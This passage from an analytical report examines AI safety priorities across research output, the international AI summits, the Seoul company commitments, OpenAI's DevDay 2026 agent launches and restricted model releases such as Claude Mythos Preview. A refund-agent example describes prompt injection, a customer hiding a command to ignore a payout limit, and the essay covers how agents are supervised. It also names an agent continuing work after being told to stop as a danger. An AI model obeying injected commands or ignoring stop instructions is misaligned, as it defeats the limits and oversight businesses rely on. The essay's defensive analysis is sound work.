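A graduate student can download an open model, run a standard set of attacks and have results within weeks. Studying how a bank's agent behaves over a year requires the bank's permission and probably a lawyer's help. When thousands more people start working on safety, most of them will do the quicker kind of study, so safety's share of papers will rise without adding much to what anyone knows about systems in use.

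Chalkidis and Søgaard add that some harms are easier to see. A researcher can label a hateful reply and train a filter to catch it, but dependence shows up only across many conversations. They also suggest that companies prioritise harms that the law covers or that put customers off, and that universities follow their lead because companies have the money, computers and staff. They say this list is based heavily on their own perceptions, but the explanations fit the high rate of company papers on accuracy.

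Strauss and colleagues partly blame concern about extinction, which they say directs attention to the model and away from the product around it. In Silva and Oduro's count, few papers deal directly with catastrophic risks, so this concern is hard to accept as the main cause. It could still have shaped the field indirectly, because much of the work on alignment began with people who held it.

Researchers who study deployed AI systems tend to work in ethics rather than safety. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields, so safety researchers have few chances to learn from ethics researchers' greater experience with audits and real-world evidence.

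Companies may also know much more than they publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. They also left system cards out of their count. A company could monitor its products closely and fix them quickly without adding a paper to any of these counts.

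## The international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

As safety's share of research papers grew, governments dropped the word "safety" from their joint statements on AI. They held four international summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The words "safety" and "risk" appear 29 times in the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and not at all in the declaration from the fourth, in New Delhi.

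Host governments set the summits' agendas, and the host changed each time, so the agendas reflect what Britain, South Korea, France and India wanted to discuss as well as what AI companies wanted. If the companies' priorities had changed in the same way as the agendas, that would be strong evidence against a shift to safe operation. The best evidence about the companies themselves is a set of promises that 16 of them made in Seoul.

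### From "safety" to "impact"

| Summit | Official title | Governments behind the final text | Companies and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Britain pressed leading developers to publish safety policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | 16 companies made safety commitments |
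| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | China signed, the US and UK refused | France announced €109 billion for AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | About $200 billion in investment pledges |

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The government also told the UK Parliament about the launch of its AI Safety Institute and a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio,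 the first in the series that Bengio and colleagues continued in 2026.

The countries at Bletchley expected to meet again at "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later summit has used that title.

Six months later, leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has an annex on cooperation between national safety institutes, whose possible joint work includes monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", which is close to safe operation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul.

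Participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to Digital Watch's copy of the *AI Action Summit* statement (2025). The statement's title refers to "inclusive and sustainable" AI for "people and the planet". Much of the attention went to spending plans, including the French commitment and a European Commission investment programme.

The New Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South. It drew heads of state and technology executives over five days and ended with investment pledges (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

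### Counting the words

The US and Britain both endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations, which makes them useful to compare. The counts for Seoul cover only the leaders' declaration, and "risk-based" counts as a mention of "risk" in every text.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 915 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 0 |
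| "Risk" or "risks" | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| "Innovation" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "Growth" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Access" | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Anda Bologa, a senior researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wrote that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The full *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published, confirms this and does not contain "safe" either. Bologa's figure of 91 endorsing countries is slightly too high because it includes international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the same total.

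Bologa describes the declaration's core promise as "growth and diffusion". Diffusion is right, but the declaration uses the word "growth" only twice, once in a heading, which is no more often than the Bletchley declaration did. The word whose use clearly increased is "access".

The words "safety" and "risk" also declined at different times. From Bletchley to Seoul, "safety" rose slightly, from about 11 to 12 mentions per thousand words, while "risk" fell from 15 to 6. The Seoul figures would change if they included the annex, which is entirely about safety research, or the ministers' statement, which discusses severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons.

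Word counts can exaggerate a change if the writers just switched to synonyms. The New Delhi declaration has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", which takes up about 100 of its 915 words. In it, governments recognize the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but they name no specific threat, though they named several at Bletchley. So they still addressed safety under another name, but much more briefly and vaguely.

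The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text. Bologa rightly complains that the text's playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, and only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

The summits grew, but newcomers' priorities alone do not seem to explain the missing words, because 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, are also on the embassy's list of endorsers. Governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 accepted a text in 2026 that did not mention risk. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated February 10, nine days before the declaration. That draft already lacked both words and is almost identical to the final version, so these governments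 had time to object.

### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

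Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit, unless it already had one. In the framework, the company would explain how it measures severe risks, at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable, and what it will do to stay below that threshold. If it could not keep the risks below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

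Bengio welcomed the promise but said regulation would have to accompany it. Some companies also used the occasion to advertise. In Meta's statement, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, mentioned that the company had launched "our latest state-of-the-art open source model, Llama 3".

The deadline was February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that only six of the 16 companies had fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI were among the ten that had not. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that four of the ten had partly complied and six had fallen short. The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and criticized every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague thresholds.

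According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation nonprofit METR's own list, ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework by March 2025, though xAI's was a draft. That count is consistent with six companies complying fully and four partly. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

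Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks, which brought the number of signatories with published frameworks to twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes.

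The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, but the other seven original signatories on METR's list published theirs afterwards. At the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that it was updating its framework in keeping with the commitments, and it later released a second version. Some companies might have written frameworks anyway, for customers or in anticipation of laws. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

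### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework does not settle whether a company will stop when it should. METR's comparison shows how many of the twelve policies contain each element:

- All twelve describe safeguards for released models.
- Nine set capability thresholds.
- Nine give conditions for halting deployment.
- Eight give conditions for halting development.

The Seoul promise covered both developing and deploying a model. By December 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had a published policy with conditions for stopping both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another five had conditions for stopping just one.

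Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same number of frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

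The frameworks cover only part of safe operation. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as plans for testing, monitoring and controlling the most capable models before deployment, and finds that they focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The safeguards for released models are relevant to daily use, but a bank can still have little idea how often its coding agent will do something it shouldn't, even if the developer's framework is excellent.

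### Why the US and UK refused to sign in Paris

According to Bologa, the two governments argued that the Paris statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security. Bologa does not say which government made which objection.

The first fits the speech that US Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him criticizing "hand-wringing about safety" and saying that restrictions would paralyze "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Vance wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it. In Seoul nine months earlier, under President Biden, the US had agreed that safety and innovation were interrelated, whereas Vance presented safety mainly as a threat to opportunity.

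Vance also warned against "ideological bias" in AI and attacked European technology laws. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the term sometimes covers misinformation and diversity. Someone who objects to those topics might still want to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, so the speech is poor evidence that the American government opposed every kind of safety work.

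The complaint about security seems to have come more from Britain. Soon after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If so, Britain refused to sign partly because it found the text too weak on the dangers it cared about most.

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. It contains less about security than Britain might have wanted. Bologa thinks it is deliberately broad, and a text without thresholds, threats or obligations would plausibly attract more signatures.

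### The case that governments retreated

Kraus, in Lawfare, sees the summits as part of a wider retreat from safety. The clearest parallel is the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. In 2023 its members started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct that included testing for biological threats. In 2024 they discussed both risks and benefits. Their 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity does not contain the word "safety" and focuses mainly on electricity grids and the risk that some countries will be left out of the technology.

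Companies let at least one safety promise lapse in the same period. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit AI's risks to elections, for instance by developing tools to detect AI-generated content. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference.

Kraus mostly blames the Trump administration, but also points to competition with China, lobbying and AI's growing commercial success. France's actions are the best evidence that Trump was not the only cause. It began planning an "action" summit before Trump's election, and in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned that the costs of complying with the EU's law could kill Mistral.

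The retreat looks smaller over a longer period. G7 governments were already enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, when their documents mostly discussed its benefits. The alarm of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and a public letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Concern at Bletchley may therefore have been unusually high, and any later summit was likely to look complacent beside it. This does not fully explain New Delhi, though, because even in 2018 G7 leaders promised to encourage industry to deal with safety and misuse.

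Research on what AI executives say only indirectly supports the view that there has been a retreat from safety. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, starts from the premise that public discussion of AI has moved from safety and ethics to rapid action, but the study measures excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. It labelled sentences in 14 texts by AI executives from 2017 to 2025 and subtracted the signs of scepticism from the signs of trust. After ChatGPT's release, the executives became more polarized and excessive trust generally increased. They also commonly acknowledged risks only to present more technology as the solution. But an executive who believes in technical fixes could still spend heavily on safety, and 14 texts is a small sample.

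### The case that the summits widened

On a more favourable reading, the summits took on the concerns of more countries while specialists continued to work on safety. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. They can do little about how a company in California tests its next model, but they can try to get computing power, train officials and make sure AI works in local languages. For them, "access" is a reasonable first priority. The Bletchley countries had already called for inclusive AI and help for developing countries, so the New Delhi summit expanded an existing theme.

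The expert work continued. Kraus lists joint testing by several national safety institutes, a push for a UN scientific panel, the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Singapore Consensus, in which researchers set out global priorities for safety research. Researchers held another exchange in Singapore in May 2026. Aviation regulators, rather than presidents, settle the details of aircraft inspection. Similarly, these expert groups are better placed than heads of government to work out how to test a model, so moving technical work to them could be a sign of progress.

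A research consensus cannot delay a model the way aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Kraus thought in August 2025 that cooperation on risk was increasingly the exception.

The Seoul declaration is the strongest reason to doubt that widening explains the change in the texts. It covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in only 680 words, so the New Delhi governments had room for both access and risk in 915 words but chose to leave risk out. The favourable reading explains the addition of access much better than the removal of safety. The evidence as a whole suggests that political leaders gave safety less attention, while expert work on it continued with less political support.

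It's hard to infer companies' priorities from the summits. Whether a company sent its chief executive to an investment summit or signed in Seoul doesn't show how carefully it tests its models, or whether it tests them at all. The clearest company record from the summits, twelve published frameworks from 20 signatories, shows an increase in written safety policies and a much smaller one in clear promises to stop.

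### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It expects the main event to cost around 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

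The word "safe" returns in the second priority, where it applies to use. That is closer to safe operation than Bletchley's emphasis on frontier models, but it is still only a heading. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said that Switzerland also wanted to stress participation by developing countries and governance that works in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

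The calls from AI company heads in September 2026 to slow down have not visibly changed the plan for the Geneva summit. At a Swiss industry forum on September 17, Rösti was confident that the summit would succeed despite a fairly small budget (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026). In late November, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) page still listed the theme and priorities from August. A slowdown could still get onto the agenda, because the office describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments and the Swiss are holding consultations and preparatory events before the summit.

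## Industry conferences and products for running AI agents

A company chooses what to announce at its own conference, so these events show its priorities more directly than the government summits do. OpenAI holds DevDay, its conference for software developers, every autumn. The main announcement on September 29, 2026, was "dots", agents that run continuously and look for useful work without waiting for instructions. OpenAI also announced several ways to limit what dots do, but gave these limits much less prominence.

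### Two years of DevDay programmes

OpenAI (2025) listed 15 sessions for DevDay 2025, including the opening keynote. None had safety or security as its main subject. The two sessions on evaluation dealt with how well AI systems do their jobs. One covered tests of reasoning and reliability, and the other was a talk by Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, on why fixed tests can't measure agents that explore and plan.

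The 2025 keynote had much the same emphasis. According to the timestamps in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Altman and his colleagues spent about 11 minutes on apps inside ChatGPT, 16 on building agents, 15 on writing code and the last few on new models. They briefly mentioned Evals, a tool for measuring an agent's performance, in the part on agents. Willison worried that connecting an agent to several sources of private data could let an attacker steal that data. He also wondered whether he could cap spending so that an agent on his website would stop once it had cost him $5 in a day.

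In the 2026 programme, OpenAI described eight sessions besides the keynote. In the only one clearly about checking what agents do, the software company Qodo presented an AI reviewer that challenges coding agents' work, and discussed when a model's confidence still needs human judgment. Most of the others were about getting more done, for example by letting OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, take on "entire problems and goals" instead of single tasks. One session out of nine is more than none out of 15, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

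### How a business supervises an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop gives the agent its own account, so its actions don't appear in the records under an employee's name. The agent can read orders and draft refunds, but it can't change customers' bank details. It can pay refunds of up to $50 by itself, but a manager has to approve anything larger.

The payment system should enforce the $50 refund limit. If the shop writes the limit only in the agent's instructions, a customer could hide a command in a complaint telling the agent to ignore the limit, a trick called prompt injection. The limit also has to apply to the total for each order, or a customer could get $120 back as three refunds of $40.

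The shop logs each request, the order the agent looked up, the amount it proposed and the name of anyone who approved it. A manager rechecks a sample of the small refunds to measure how often the agent is wrong. For large refunds, the shop can compare the agent's drafts with the manager's decisions.

The shop can then work out whether its limit makes sense. Suppose it gets 1,000 refund requests a month, of which 900 are for $50 or less and average $30, while the other 100 average $200. If a manager needs three minutes to check a request, checking all of them takes 50 hours and checking only the large ones takes five. If the agent wrongly pays 2% of the small requests, the shop loses $540 a month but saves 45 hours of the manager's time, which is cheap at $12 an hour. Letting the agent pay the large refunds too would save another five hours but lose $400 at the same error rate, so it's only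 worth it if the manager's time costs more than $80 an hour.

Suppose the records show that the agent gets only 0.5% of the large refunds wrong. The expected loss falls to $100, and the shop has a good reason to stop checking those refunds. So the same records that make the agent safer to run can also justify giving it more freedom.

OpenAI says its products include many of these controls. According to its *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need a person's approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change that setting. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* states that only a workspace's owners or administrators can add custom apps, and that each user must link an account before using one. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally, including what the agent can access, when a person must approve its actions and what records it leaves.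 These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products, and they don't show how often the controls fail or how many customers switch them off.

### What OpenAI announced at DevDay 2026

In *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) counted 25 launches at OpenAI's annual event and summarized them in 19 entries. Two entries, Private Intelligence and Codex Security Cloud, are mainly about safety or security. Two others, specialist dots and the Decisions API, offer more autonomy within limits that a business sets. Most of the rest are about faster or cheaper models, new Codex features, collaboration, and ways to sell software through ChatGPT.

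These launches had the most bearing on autonomy or control:

| Launch | More autonomy | More control |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Work continuously, on several projects at once, with access to over 4,000 apps | Users choose the apps and set rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts |
| Specialist dots | Do jobs in accounting, marketing or law | The employer configures them centrally |
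| Codex in the cloud | Keeps coding after the user closes the laptop | Users can follow its progress from a phone |
| Decisions API | Makes choices in a fraction of a second | The model can pick only from preset options |
| Private Intelligence | | Safety checks without storing customers' content |
| Codex Security Cloud | Scans code continuously and prepares fixes | Finds security flaws in the customer's code |

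The Decisions API is a narrow control. A business gives the system a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). That would stop the shop's agent from inventing a third outcome, such as a refund plus a free holiday, but not from approving a fraudulent claim, because "approve" is on the list.

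Some of the limits on dots are more substantial. Each dot has its own cloud computer, which is separate from the user's computer by default. Users can open the cloud computer to see what the dot is doing. A dot can log in to websites with saved passwords without exposing them to the model. When a dot has no instructions and is looking for ways to help, it has read-only access to the user's apps, so it can't send messages or change anything.

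OpenAI is less clear about which ordinary tasks need a person's approval. In its promotional film, one dot prepares a software release and waits for approval before sending it out. Another gets a child a place in an after-school class as soon as registration opens. Dots are supposed to ask before doing anything important, but parents could easily disagree about whether signing up a child counts as important.

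### What came first on stage

Altman began the keynote with three features that Codex users had requested. The keynote then covered dots, which 赛博禅心 describes at much greater length than the features. Altman wanted a dot to feel like magic that "it just does for you without you having to ask". He suggested giving it a continuing responsibility, as one might give an engineer or a chief of staff. His examples included watching for bug reports, fixing the bugs and drafting the changes for review.

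This part of the presentation ended with safeguards. Altman said GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, was OpenAI's best-aligned model, and the presentation covered how users could restrict a dot's apps and its use of a computer. Altman then introduced ChatGPT Space, where teams share documents with their dots. Next, Holly Li from OpenAI's product team demonstrated a dot called Dottie, describing it as a second pair of eyes and, more importantly, a second pair of hands. Dottie had already read users' feedback and updated a calendar that morning.

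Huamani (2026), in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, reported that Altman avoided mentioning security concerns about the company's most advanced models, though OpenAI had said only the day before that it was holding back a new model because of such concerns. Altman did talk about safeguards, but he presented control as a feature of the product and left out the problems that make it necessary. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, he did make a claim about capability, saying that OpenAI now has an AI "research intern".

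OpenAI's website followed a similar order. The first three headings in *Introducing dots* are about dots working alone, being an extension of the user and working where the user works. The fourth is about control, but it has three subsections, more than any other heading. None of the five headings in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentions safety.

OpenAI gave more detail on the safeguards in a separate post the same day, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). It has sections on secure sign-ins, rules that users write themselves, and the check before a dot acts. OpenAI let search engines list the product announcement but not this post, though that may have been an oversight.

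The dots announcement has a section on control headed "You're always in control". OpenAI had made the same claim about earlier agents, and Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined it critically. The campaign group sees a great risk that AI companies, and the data their agents collect, will become targets for exploitation. Choosing which apps a dot can open doesn't remove that risk, because the dot still has to read what is in those apps.

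### Whether supervision or autonomy sells the product

Safe operation may have become a selling point because businesses refuse to hand work to agents they can't supervise. The best evidence comes from products for companies with sensitive data. Some of these customers want OpenAI to discard their data immediately after processing it. But OpenAI argues in *Our commitment to zero data retention* that some dangers become visible only across many interactions or during a long task, such as when an agent keeps working after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI could miss these dangers if it keeps no data.

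*OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was previewing Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for possible misuse and pass on limited warnings without showing OpenAI's staff what the customer wrote. The Private Intelligence launch at DevDay seems to build on it. OpenAI would have had little reason to develop such a system unless it wanted to keep monitoring these customers' agents and expected the customers to refuse ordinary monitoring.

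Other companies also sell tools for supervising agents. Employers can connect specialist dots to Agent 365, a product for tracking a company's agents that Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference in November 2025. Nvidia launched a safety platform for agents shortly before DevDay, and Scribner reports that Altman hinted at a similar one from OpenAI. This suggests that OpenAI sees a market for such platforms.

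These products may instead exist mainly to sell more autonomy. The refund example shows why a vendor would want that, since good records let a customer hand over more work, which increases use of the model. The order of the keynote fits this explanation, and so do some of the prices. OpenAI's new Ultrafast service runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times as fast for six times the standard price, and a new $500 subscription includes 25 times as much use as the Plus plan. OpenAI promoted its new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price.

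Reviewers also singled out what the products could do. In *Vibe Check*, Scribner and Shipper (2026) each chose the five launches they thought mattered most. Both lists include dots, Space and the Decisions API but omit Private Intelligence and Codex Security Cloud.

A keynote probably understates how much supervision matters to sales, because it has to excite developers and the people who want to use an agent. At a bank, someone else has to approve the purchase, and that person is more likely to read a security whitepaper than to watch a keynote demo. OpenAI can therefore emphasize autonomy on stage and still lose the sale if the controls are poor.

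On balance, OpenAI advertises its agents' autonomy, but it needs to offer supervision to sell them to cautious businesses. At DevDay, the company gave attention to controls without giving less to capability, so it broadened its emphasis rather than shifting it to safe operation.

Vendors' documents show only what vendors expect their customers to ask for. The most useful evidence of what buyers would refuse would come from businesses that had turned down an agent and could explain why. The AI Agent Index provides indirect evidence that buyers don't insist on published safety results, since the developers of most of the products it covers disclosed none. Large customers may get such results privately, though, and a business may care more about its own approval settings than about the developer's tests.

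Consumers seem less cautious. Huamani writes that Muse, Meta's rival to dots, "exploded in popularity" within a week of Meta's own conference. But someone who lets an agent book dinner can tolerate an occasional wrong booking, while a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a month has to pay for every mistake.

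## How new models are launched, from GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5.2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, but released only a much smaller version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

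Some researchers thought it was a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while making its results harder to reproduce. OpenAI had also let journalists try the full model before the announcement, which added to the suspicion.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November, after nine months of restriction, and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. For the last three of those months, a close substitute was available to anyone, because two recent Brown University graduates had built and released their own copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

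The lack of misuse doesn't show that OpenAI's concern was insincere, because OpenAI couldn't have known in February how things would turn out. But it gave up very little by delaying, since it wasn't selling GPT-2. In 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and charged for access. That let it cut off abusive users but was also a good way to make money, so keeping control of a model has been weak evidence of caution ever since.

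### System cards, and two launches without them

OpenAI published a 60-page system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers out of the model, and the card gave examples of the model's answers before and after OpenAI's safety training. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer. It kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition and safety.

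Other companies published similar documents, which got longer over time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. A longer card gives outsiders more to check, though it can still leave out important information.

Two important models came out in spring 2025 without model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and soon opened it to free users of its Gemini app. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on April 16, about three weeks after the launch.

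OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. That rule would be reasonable if someone other than OpenAI decided which models were at the frontier. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a card. Google's excuse had the same weakness, since Google decided which models counted as experimental.

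In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be right. Automated tests quickly repeat checks that someone has already thought of, but finding an unexpected problem usually takes people and time.

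### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a "differential access program". Such a program is meant to let defenders use a powerful tool before attackers can. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* puts the number of organizations at about 150.

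Anthropic's reason was that the model had become much better at finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and at writing exploits, the code or inputs that use a known weakness to break in. An attacker needs both skills. A defender who finds a weakness first can repair it, so a few months of exclusive access could make a lot of software safer. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

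Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up over previous frontier models". The institute reported continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But the simulated networks were easy targets, and Quinn reported that the institute could not tell at the time whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

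Others distrusted the whole presentation. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who complained that Anthropic was promoting a powerful model that people couldn't evaluate for themselves, and who asked what role humans had played in finding the vulnerabilities. The podcast host Rob Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model days after the announcement and was accused of exaggerating. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

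### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. The research group, which tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models could be smaller than the estimates suggest, but there was very likely a large jump over the trend.

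Epoch AI also explains why some people saw no gap. Evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. An early one was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the one that Glasswing partners received was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, which made those benchmarks too easy to show a difference.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear, because no benchmark measures it and still leaves models room to improve. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview came out.

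But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. A 262% rise means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities, so if the organizations spent four times as much looking for them, they would have found slightly fewer per dollar than before. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to check this.

Curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, is a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Mozilla was more impressed and rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of vulnerability.

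Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview is probably better because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which weaknesses are serious. That could still save a security team a lot of work. If each report takes an hour to check, a team would need 25 hours to check 20 real reports and five false ones, but 220 hours if there were 200 false ones.

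### Caution or advertisement

The model's ability to write exploits held up when outsiders examined it, which suggests that the restriction was not only an advertisement. Epoch AI thinks wide availability would probably have forced companies to patch software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That is a good reason to give defenders a head start, and a better one than OpenAI had in 2019, when the danger was mostly a guess.

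The weaker evidence on finding vulnerabilities doesn't undermine this reason much. Even if the spike came from the credits rather than the model, organizations were finding weaknesses before the public got access, which was the program's purpose.

Anthropic also gained from it. The announcement implied that the company had the best model in the world, and it introduced that model to about 150 organizations, many of which could become large customers. The announcement also described a leap in both skills, although the public evidence clearly supports a leap in only one. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it was giving away its own product.

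It is hard to measure how much Anthropic gave up. It lost about two months of public sales of its strongest model, which should count as a costly commitment. But when it released a model of this class in June, it expected to be so short of computing capacity that it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks. It may therefore have been unable to serve many more customers in April, and so have lost fewer sales.

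So the restriction was probably both a precaution and an advertisement. The two are compatible because a company that holds back a dangerous model has good reason to tell people how powerful it is. A restricted release can therefore raise a company's reputation for capability as much as for safety, which makes the industry's priorities harder to judge from such releases.

### How Fable 5 reached the public

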